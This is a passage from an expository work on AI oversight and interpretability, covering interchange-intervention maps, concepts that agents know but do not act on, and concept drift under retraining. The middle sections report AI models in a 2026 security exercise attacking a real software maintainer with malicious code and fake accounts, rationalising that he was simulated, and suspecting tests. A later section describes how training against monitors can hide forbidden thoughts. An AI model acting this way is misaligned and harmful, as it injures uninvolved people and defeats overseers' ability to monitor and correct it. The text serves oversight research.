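The proof builds the map one layer at a time. If a layer needs one coordinate for a concept and one spare coordinate, we can number the states the layer can reach and give state n the code (n, n). Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole state. Because the layer preserves the input, either coordinate also determines the input, and therefore the value the concept should have.

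Next, we copy the concept's coordinate from state 7 into state 3. The resulting code, (7, 3), belongs to no ordinary state, so the map's builder can choose which activations it stands for. The numbers 7 and 3 identify both inputs, so the builder can run the algorithm on them and find that the output should be, say, "yes". The builder then assigns the code (7, 3) to unused activations that make the rest of the network output "yes". There are always enough of these because activations are continuous. If one setting clearly leads to "yes", so do infinitely many nearby settings, and the numbered states can't use them all.

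Doing this for every mixed code gives a perfect score. The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn suitable activations into an output. The rest of the proof extends the table to later layers and makes the map invertible everywhere.

The theorem's assumptions are mild for large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, almost certainly preserves the information in its input when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding. Some models can't produce every output, but such models seem to be rare in practice. The theorem's main limitation is that it shows a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

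### What happened in real networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They compared three kinds: no re-coding, where each concept sits in particular neurons; linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations; and non-linear maps, built from invertible neural networks of adjustable size.

The first experiments used small networks trained to compare two pairs of items, each item a list of four numbers. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the two concepts separate there. But accuracy was close to perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

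The second task was indirect object identification. The model is given an unfinished sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi. The sentence ends just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate concept, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Sutter and colleagues looked for this concept in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released versions from many stages of training.

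With random weights, models of all four sizes aligned with the algorithm with 100% accuracy under a non-linear map, although none of them could do the task. After full training, only the two larger models could do it. The two smaller ones still aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately than when their weights were random.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so these results go beyond it. They are possible because the score counts only runs with a swap. In a run without a swap, the map re-codes the activations and converts them straight back, which changes nothing, so the network still gives its own wrong answer. After a swap, the map can insert the right answer.

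A third experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task compares three pairs, and two formulas solve it:

- the long form, "the first and second pairs match, or the second and third pairs match"
- the short form, "the second pair matches, and so does the first or the third"

The formulas always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate concepts. For example, only the short form has a step for "the second pair matches". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each formula, then tested both networks for both formulas. These are the approximate scores from the second layer on:

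| Network trained to use | Map | Score for its own formula | Score for the other formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| Short form | Linear | 100% | 65% |
| Either | Non-linear | 100% | Close to 100% |

This is the most damaging result for non-linear maps, because the networks were competent and the right answer was known. A researcher using a flexible map could have appeared to find either formula in either network. The linear maps' success is less impressive than it looks, because training deliberately placed the concepts in particular neurons, where a linear map can easily find them.

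Learned maps have limits. One proposed algorithm for comparing two pairs copies the whole first item into an intermediate step, and it scored only about 50% under every family of maps. When the researchers trained the non-linear map on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it stayed below 55% even on its training data, apparently because the map was too small to memorise that many examples.

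In the main experiment on sentences, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test used entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights but still scored 100% on the trained version, where a linear map also did reasonably well. Testing on unfamiliar names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. It is not enough to test on new inputs of the same kind, because the networks for comparing pairs passed that test with random weights or with the wrong formula.

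### Which maps should count as evidence

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores in another way, but if they allow every map, they will find every concept. Nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy a more complex map must add to justify its complexity. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier and never settled it. That argument arose because a powerful probe can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the network.

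Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a network can implement an algorithm without the algorithm explaining the network's behaviour. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any re-coding, however arbitrary, makes the two agree, because such a re-coding lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried or after further training, and an arbitrary re-coding doesn't help with that.

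A map should count as evidence about a network if the concept it locates keeps working on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a child who can tell whether a pair of pictures of shapes and a pair of pictures of faces are alike. A child with a general idea of "same" should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we conclude that the earlier success came from something narrower. They also cite work in which researchers located concepts with linear maps alone and used them to predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two others.

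They also stress that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps that the theorem guarantees. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first item, but for the others the researchers learned maps with high scores even on networks with random weights. Difficulty in learning a map is therefore not a reliable sign that a claim is false. The requirement that a concept work on new kinds of input has better support, since it agrees with the experiment on unfamiliar names.

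On this view, linearity is an empirical assumption about how networks store concepts. It is plausible because a later layer can easily pick up information stored linearly, and researchers have relied on it successfully in studying arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly. The evidence from large language models is disputed. Some arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same finding as evidence of linear concepts that need several dimensions, and say nobody has yet found a non-linear concept with a causal role in a large pretrained language model.

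How the scores change during training gives linear maps some support. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn the sentence task at about training step 3,000. The most complex map scored close to 100% from the start, so its score doesn't show when the model learned the task. Simpler non-linear maps reached 100% later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear hypothesis because of this, but can't justify the inference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may be learning part of the task.

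Other researchers have shown that linear maps can also mislead when a swap changes a network's answer through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. The concept then appears to control the output, although the network normally gets its answer by a different route. Defenders of the method replied that such a map still lets people predict and control the network. An overseer can use a dormant pathway to steer an agent, but can't learn from it how the agent chooses its acts when nobody is steering.

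### Several algorithms in one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many formulas compute XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse."

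They began with two candidate algorithms and tried to match each intermediate step to sets of neurons, without rotating the activations. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then worked in the opposite direction, searching for circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. They found 85, and each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

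As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that matched perfectly rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such explanation. Looking for the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

These networks are tiny, and when a task has only four possible inputs, many formulas can give the same output for every input. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline levelled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in just its last few layers. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

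Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. But explanations that agree on all the tested inputs can disagree on others, so an overseer who is satisfied with prediction still has to ask which inputs the prediction covers.

Suppose the agent in the two-heater room has a network that computes one number from the two temperatures and turns the heaters down when that number exceeds 25. A researcher tests the network on records from the years of central heating, when both halves of the room were always equally warm. Copying the number from one run to another changes the output exactly as it would if the number were the average temperature or the temperature of the hottest spot. Both hypotheses therefore score 100%, with the same neuron and no re-coding. The researcher can tell which temperature the number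 represents only by testing inputs in which the two halves differ.

### What "the agent represents the rule" can mean

Suppose a developer tells an overseer that an agent represents the rule "no spot above 30 degrees", with an interchange intervention accuracy of 98%. The overseer can conclude little from this figure without knowing which maps the developer allowed. With a flexible non-linear map, the same procedure might score 98% on a copy of the network with random weights, in which case the result is no evidence about what the agent has learned.

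A linear map that scores 98% on the trained network and close to chance on the random copy is much better evidence. It supports the claim that, on inputs like those tested, changing certain coordinates changes the agent's output in the same way that changing the hottest spot's temperature would change the rule-following algorithm's output. A probe can't establish that much. Other concepts might still do equally well on the same inputs, so the developer should also report scores for the likeliest alternatives, especially "average temperature", including on inputs where the concepts would lead to different outputs.

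Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so a network can score 98% and still fail in rare cases that may matter more than the rest. If only 1% of the test pairs depend on a hot wall, a network that ignores hot walls can still score 99%. The overseer therefore needs a separate score for the cases the rule is about.

Failing to find the concept is also only weak evidence that the agent lacks it. The agent may store it non-linearly, in a different layer, or in more coordinates than the developer allowed for. Further training can also change how the agent stores a concept, so that the old map no longer locates it. An overseer who finds no trace of "hottest spot" with a linear map has learned only that they can't use that map to monitor or steer the agent.

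## Agents that know a rule's terms but do not act on them

Suppose a developer uses a linear map to find the concept "hottest spot" in an agent's network, and the map scores high on the cases that matter. The overseer still has to find out which of the agent's outputs depend on the concept, because an agent can use a concept to answer questions about a rule and use something else to choose its actions.

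### A concept that changes the answer but not the act

Let s be the agent's activations in some situation, C the true value of a concept there, and g a probe for the concept. Let s[C←c] be the activations after an interchange intervention, which copies in the concept's value from another run, has set the concept to c. Let π be the function from activations to the chosen act. Two conditions can hold together:

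- **The concept is decodable.** g(s) = C in every situation tested.
- **The concept is inert for action.** π(s[C←0]) = π(s[C←1]) in every situation tested.

For example, suppose a rule allows an agent in the two-heater room to heat the left wall only if there is wet laundry and nobody is resting against that wall. The agent stores one number that is 1 if somebody is resting there and another that is 1 if there is wet laundry. When asked whether heating the wall would hurt anyone, it answers yes exactly when the first number is 1. But it heats the wall whenever there is wet laundry, even if somebody is resting against it.

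If all four combinations are equally likely, copying the first number from one run to another gives these scores:

| Output compared with the rule-following algorithm | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer to the question | 100% |
| The act, over all pairs of runs | 75% |
| The act, when there is laundry and the copied value says somebody is there | 0% |

A developer who tests only the agent's answers will report that it represents the rule perfectly. To learn whether the rule constrains the agent, the developer has to test what the agent does and score the conflicts separately, because an overall average can hide failures in those cases.

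Outside testers usually can't overwrite a large commercial model's activations, but they can change the text it works from and then compare its statements with its actions.

### Replaying a real incident

In a July 2026 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

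Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the exercise's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and that the model tried permitted methods before it turned to the maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

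Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary, and this gave the researchers a place to intervene:

1. Take the summary from the moment when the model was about to submit the malicious code.
2. Replace words that wrongly described real people as simulated with neutral ones.
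3. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer is a real outsider and that the attack would affect real people.
4. In one set of runs, let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another AI system invents realistic results for its actions.
5. In a separate set, ask the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the exercise.

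They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications. A run counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs. The sample is small, but this result would be unlikely if the true attack rate were much below 86%, so the model's behavior changed far less than its answers did.

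The answers and the acts came from different runs, as Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out, so the result does not show that the model called the attack harmful and then carried it out in the same run. Separate runs are the better design here because asking the question first could have changed what the model did, and the overseer wants to know how the agent behaves when nobody asks.

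The researchers had more success when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find even that rate worrying, though they note that such instructions would normally reach a model in its main prompt, not in a summary.

The rule "Do not harm outsiders" constrains an agent only if the agent concludes from "this person is an outsider whom the attack would harm" that it should not attack. Mythos 5 could identify such a person when asked, and it usually stopped when somebody else told it not to attack. But an overseer can't give that instruction for every outsider in advance, which is why the rule uses a general concept.

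Mythos 5 was the most extreme of the seven models in the main comparison, but five others from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

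### Harmfulness and refusal inside the network

Experiments on smaller, open models can get closer to showing a model's internal estimate of harm while it acts, which editing text can't show. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a chat model's activations at the end of the user's request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins, mainly reflect whether the model is going to refuse.

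They extracted a direction from each place, which is a fixed pattern of activation that separates one group of requests from the other. They then added each direction to the model's activations while it processed new requests. Adding the harmfulness direction could make the model judge a harmless request harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it refuse a request without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful.

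The harmfulness and refusal signals can also separate without anyone directly changing the activations. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse, weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In these cases the network still contains the concept the rule depends on, but that concept no longer controls the reply.

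Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and it performed about as well as, or better than, a dedicated safety classifier across several kinds of jailbreak. An overseer can therefore use an agent's own concept as the labelling function for an outside shield, even if the agent does not act on that concept. But these experiments concern single requests whose wording makes the harm visible. Mythos 5 had to infer the harm from scattered evidence during a task lasting many hours, and nobody has shown that the same signal would have been present.

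### Why the judgement did not govern the act

The model may have acted this way because it believed it was in a test, because it never considered the harm while planning, or because it weighed the harm and put its task first.

Mythos 5 often wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before acting, that the maintainer was simulated. If it sincerely believed this, its mistake was about a fact rather than the rule. Better information should correct a sincere mistake, but the clarifications left the attack rate unchanged. Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human developer who uses such an assistant would have that file too.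 In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable. This argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

The most telling test repeated the question after every turn of an attack that had started from the fully clarified summary. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the attack went on, but its stated belief was following its actions rather than the evidence. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during the attack and found that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favour of one in only a single run.

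Anthropic had found the same pattern in September 2026, when it assessed a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. In several places, the model responded to such evidence by saying that it could take the same next step whether the network was real or simulated, which is close to the definition of an inert concept. The concept still had some effect, because the model did stop when it saw unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

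Anthropic had earlier said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from its statements. Its analysis of the model's activations weakly suggested that some statements were more confident than the internal state behind them or inconsistent with it.

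The idea that harm never came up has better support. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks in AISI's replays included any explicit reasoning about harm. Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, as Bot Mutiny reports them, tested what happens when harm does come up:

| Starting point of the replay | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Attacked in 83% | Attacked in 13%, after its reasoning noted possible harm to real people |
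| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped in 2% | Stopped in 5%, after evidence showed that the developers were real |

The first row is the best evidence that the model's concept of harm can control what it does, at least when the thought of harm is present as it chooses a plan. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" explains the second row, which may be right, but the edits differed in kind as well as timing. The early edit put a thought into the model's reasoning, while the late one changed the evidence and left the model to draw the conclusion. AISI's clarifications were also late and mostly factual. Inserting the same thought late in the attack, and the same fact early, would show whether timing or the model's failure to draw the conclusion matters more.

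Mythos 5 seems to have rarely considered harm while forming its plan, and afterwards to have reasoned its way to whatever beliefs the plan required. This fits the evidence better than a deliberate trade-off between the harm and the task, based on accurate beliefs. A model making that trade-off should have stopped when the attack was useless for the task. But when one of AISI's 16 clarifications said that the attack would not lead to the hidden data, Mythos 5 attacked anyway, and when questioned during these attacks, it increasingly said that attacking would help. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, because reaching convenient conclusions helps a model finish tasks. They can't confirm this without information about the training.

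Agents can also differ in which terms of a rule they act on. In another of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. "Authorised" therefore affected the model's actions in a way that "real" did not, so an overseer has to test each term of a rule separately.

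### Whether newer models have closed the gap

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises in which an attack on an outsider was possible but out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it held back, what reason it mainly gave in its chain of thought:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
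|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but their reasoning suggests that only Opus 5.5 was following the rule. GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs reached the text limit and ended early.

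Anthropic's later models attack less often, both in its own replays and in AISI's. In Anthropic's October replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the two organisations disagree about the cause. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, and it found in September that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI answers that the newer models are also much better at detecting alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, far less often than the newer models did, so suspicion of being tested could rarely have improved its behaviour.

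A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is judging its conduct, or worse because it thinks its targets are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. An overseer still can't dismiss that figure, because models sometimes suspect a simulation in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic from real use. A rule that binds an agent only when the agent thinks the stakes are real would fail in some of those cases.

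### Following written specifications

AI companies publish documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Tests of whether the models comply look for the same gap in everyday conversation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took more than 100 statements from these documents, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge whether the replies complied. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A company's model can therefore break a rule in its replies even though it recognises the violation when judging them.

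Some apparent violations are disagreements about what a term covers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 cases in which the replies of 12 leading models diverged significantly on requests where two legitimate principles conflicted. Such divergence often pointed to a contradiction or an ambiguity in the specification. The AI models used to judge whether replies complied with the specification agreed with each other only moderately.

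When readers disagree like this, a low compliance score doesn't show whether the agent ignored the rule or read it differently. AISI's design avoids the problem by comparing an agent's acts with its own judgement of the same situation. If an agent does something it judges harmful, a dispute over the meaning of "harm" doesn't excuse it. But the comparison detects only inconsistency, so an agent that sincerely applies too narrow a concept of harm will pass. The overseer can catch that agent only by checking its judgements against people's.

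## When the agent's concepts or the world change

Suppose an overseer has found the concept "somebody is resting against the left wall" in an agent's network and has confirmed that this concept controls the heaters in the cases that matter. The developer then trains the agent for another month so that it dries laundry faster. The overseer tested the old network, and the new one may store the concept differently or draw distinctions that the rule's author never considered. The room may change too, for instance if somebody moves a bookcase in front of the fan.

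### Which re-codings are safe

Retraining can change how a network stores its concepts without losing any information. According to a theorem by Zaghw and colleagues, every constructive abstraction is guaranteed to survive such a change only if the change doesn't mix the groups of features that hold different concepts. The mixing in their example would break the rule about the wall.

Let X₁ be 1 if somebody is resting against the wall, and let X₂ be 1 if there is wet laundry. The old network stores both numbers. The new one stores Y₁, which is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ, and Y₂, which equals X₂.

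| Somebody there (X₁) | Wet laundry (X₂) | New network (Y₁, Y₂) | New network after setting X₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the last column, the two numbers are always equal. To make the new network treat the wall as free, a developer has to copy Y₂ into Y₁, whereas writing a 0 into Y₁ was enough in the old network. A developer who still writes a 0 makes the new network represent somebody at the wall whenever there is laundry. A monitor that still reads Y₁ as "somebody there" reports an empty wall in the bottom row, where the agent has a reason to heat the wall and the rule forbids it.

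The new network still contains both facts, but reading "somebody there" now takes both numbers.

Zaghw and colleagues prove that no larger class of re-codings is safe by using an abstraction that discards nothing, in which each concept is the complete contents of one group. If this abstraction still holds after a re-coding, each group's old contents can be calculated from just one new group. Because the re-coding loses no information, each of these calculations is reversible, so the re-coding must have acted on each group separately.

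Even a safe re-coding makes a monitor fail unless someone updates it. If retraining swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 in the first feature, the concept keeps its own place and its causal role, but the old monitor is wrong every time. The theorem guarantees that a correct concept map still exists on the same groups, but the developer has to find it.

An unsafe re-coding can also leave a particular concept intact. Suppose the network stores "somebody there" as a mismatch between two binary numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a second concept as a mismatch between x₃ and x₄. Retraining then flips both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1. This mixes the two groups, so it breaks some abstractions built on them, but x₁ and x₂ still differ in exactly the cases where they did before. A developer who finds that retraining has mixed two groups should therefore retest the concept before discarding it.

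Zaghw and colleagues also tried carrying concepts from one network to another. They used autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. Each input was a list of ten numbers generated from four hidden values, two of which served as the concepts, and each code had two groups of two numbers. The test went as follows:

1. Train one reference network and ten others separately, without concept labels.
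2. Use labelled examples to learn which group of the reference code holds each concept and how to compute the concept from it.
3. Run the same inputs through the reference network and another network, and fit a map between the matching groups of their codes. This step needs no labels.
4. Set a concept to a new value in the reference code, choosing the nearest code with that value, and use the map to make the same edit in the other network.
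5. Compare the network's output with the list that the hidden values would have produced if only that concept had changed.

Only four of the ten additional networks reconstructed their inputs well enough to be included. In those four, the edited outputs had errors between 0.009 and 0.012, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. They had errors of about 0.008 when simply reconstructing an input, so the transferred edits added little error.

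An overseer who keeps a copy of the old network could use step 3 to link it to the retrained one without relabelling anything. But the structure of these autoencoders matched the process that generated the data, and that match favours separate groups. Zaghw and colleagues leave tests on real neural networks to future work.

Training can also lead an agent to represent concepts in ways the monitor can't detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned of this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. If a developer penalises an agent whenever a monitor detects a forbidden thought, training favours agents that have fewer such thoughts, but also agents whose forbidden thoughts the monitor misses. The re-coding in the table would avoid the penalty in the very case the monitor is meant to catch.

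### Carrying a rule into a new picture of the world

A re-coding preserves exactly the distinctions the agent already made, but learning changes them, so an old concept may have no exact counterpart. In de Blanc's corridor example, the agent first models the corridor as having four cells and then finds a fifth. Whether its goal has an exact counterpart in the new model depends on which cell the goal refers to.

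His search matched the new middle cell about equally to the two old middle cells. Applying that translation to two different goals gives these scores for the five new cells:

| Goal in the old model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, which lets us match the ends of the two models. The middle cells all look alike, so the second goal, which is not one of de Blanc's, now gives half credit for being in a cell that the goal's author never considered. That may be tolerable for a goal, but if the rule had been "never enter the second cell", somebody would have to decide whether the new cell is forbidden.

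De Blanc considered defining goals in terms of sensor inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but rejected this because the agent may find a way to manipulate those inputs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, a linear map from the features in one description of events to the features in another. If an agent tracks the temperatures L and R in the two-heater room, a linear map can give the average, which is half of L plus half of R. It can't give the temperature of the hottest spot, because no weighted sum of L and R always equals the larger of the two. The agent could still compute that temperature from L and R, but an overseer who looks only for linear translations will miss it unless the agent also tracks the size of the gap between L and R.

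An agent that can't form a better model may pursue a strange goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that wants diamonds and can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When its experiments reveal quantum physics, the simplest such universe that fits the data contains a giant computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer and no longer cares about the real carbon around the agent itself.

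New knowledge can also split a category. Somebody who learns that some carbon atoms have more neutrons than others, and so are heavier, has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know which parts of a human mind it has. Further facts about its brain don't settle the question, because the answer depends on what we value. In the room, an agent might learn that a glowing panel can burn somebody even though the air is at 25 degrees. The rule's "hottest spot" could then mean either the hottest air or the hottest surface.

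The agent could ask the overseer whenever a category splits, but it would first have to find the overseer in its new model, which means translating the term "overseer" too. According to Arbital, such shifts will probably happen well before an agent discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. This could easily happen during an ordinary month of retraining.

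### Concepts that good predictors must share

Some concepts may survive these changes because every agent that predicts the world well has to represent them in some form. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent can be certain that its concept is a function of another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with its own hidden quantity, called a latent. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that once the latent is known, learning X₁ doesn't help predict X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

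The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. We can work out the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no information about a distant chunk.

In the exact case, a short argument shows that redundancy is enough:

1. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two always agree.
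2. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary. Once Bob's latent has a value, Alice's therefore has only one possible value.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too.

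In the two-heater room, let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of two sensors, one in each half. While the fan keeps the halves equally warm, either sensor reveals the temperature almost exactly, and their readings have nothing else in common. "Room temperature" is then very nearly a natural latent. Any agent that predicts both sensors in the same way and can explain why they agree must have something that determines the room temperature.

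If a bookcase blocks the fan and the heaters run independently, you can't work out the average from either sensor alone. Knowing the average also makes the halves more dependent on each other, because if L = 45 and M = 25, R must be 5. "Room temperature" now fails both conditions, although its definition hasn't changed. An agent that learns about the room after the bookcase is in place may never form the concept.

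Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. Suppose either observation alone leaves r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and the error in Bob's mediation is m bits. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent then leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

The worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The coin is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Alice's concept is whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept. The flips are independent given the bias, so m is 0 and the bound is about 0.12 bits. Because Alice's concept is yes-or-no, the best guess at it based on the bias is wrong at most 6% of the time.

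An overseer should check where those errors occur. In the coin example, they cluster where the bias is close to one half, so either heads or tails could easily be the majority. For a rule that sets a limit, the corresponding cases are those near the limit, and an agent that gains by getting close to it will produce many of them.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, while an overseer mostly worries about agents that predict better than people do. The result can fail when the two agree only approximately, as is conceded in the discussion under the online version of *Natural Latents*, though a variant partly avoids this. A previously announced proof would have extended the theory to concepts satisfying looser, probabilistic conditions, but it was withdrawn after a fatal flaw was found. The theory also comes with a warning against applying it directly to language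 models.

A reader there raises a further difficulty for rules about people: humans often care about things that ordinary sensors can't come close to determining, such as whether a patient would have lived without treatment. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has a matching concept for them.

### How alien an AI's concepts might be

Wentworth's broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that most human concepts keep only the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. Wentworth says this information is usually tiny compared with the full detail. The hypothesis also holds that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what words could refer to before hearing it.

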